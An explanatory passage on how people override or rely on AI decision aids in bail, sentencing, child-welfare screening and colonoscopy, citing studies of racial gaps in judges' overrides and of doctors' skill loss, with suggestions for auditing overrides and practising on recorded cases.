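People who are free to override AI advice may not do so well or fairly. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Maryland, clerical mistakes made some sentencing recommendations for violent offences wrong. Judges tended to reject the ones that were too harsh but accept the ones that were too lenient. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable racial gap in Allegheny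 County. After the county began using its model, investigations of high-risk cases rose for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children. An organisation can check for such patterns by reviewing a sample that includes both cases in which staff followed the AI and cases in which they overrode it.

The Decoder reports that experts responded to the colonoscopy study by calling for performance monitoring and regular practice without AI. Doctors who practise without AI on real patients may miss growths that it would have found. Practising on recorded colonoscopies with known findings would avoid this risk and show how each doctor's unaided detection rate was changing.
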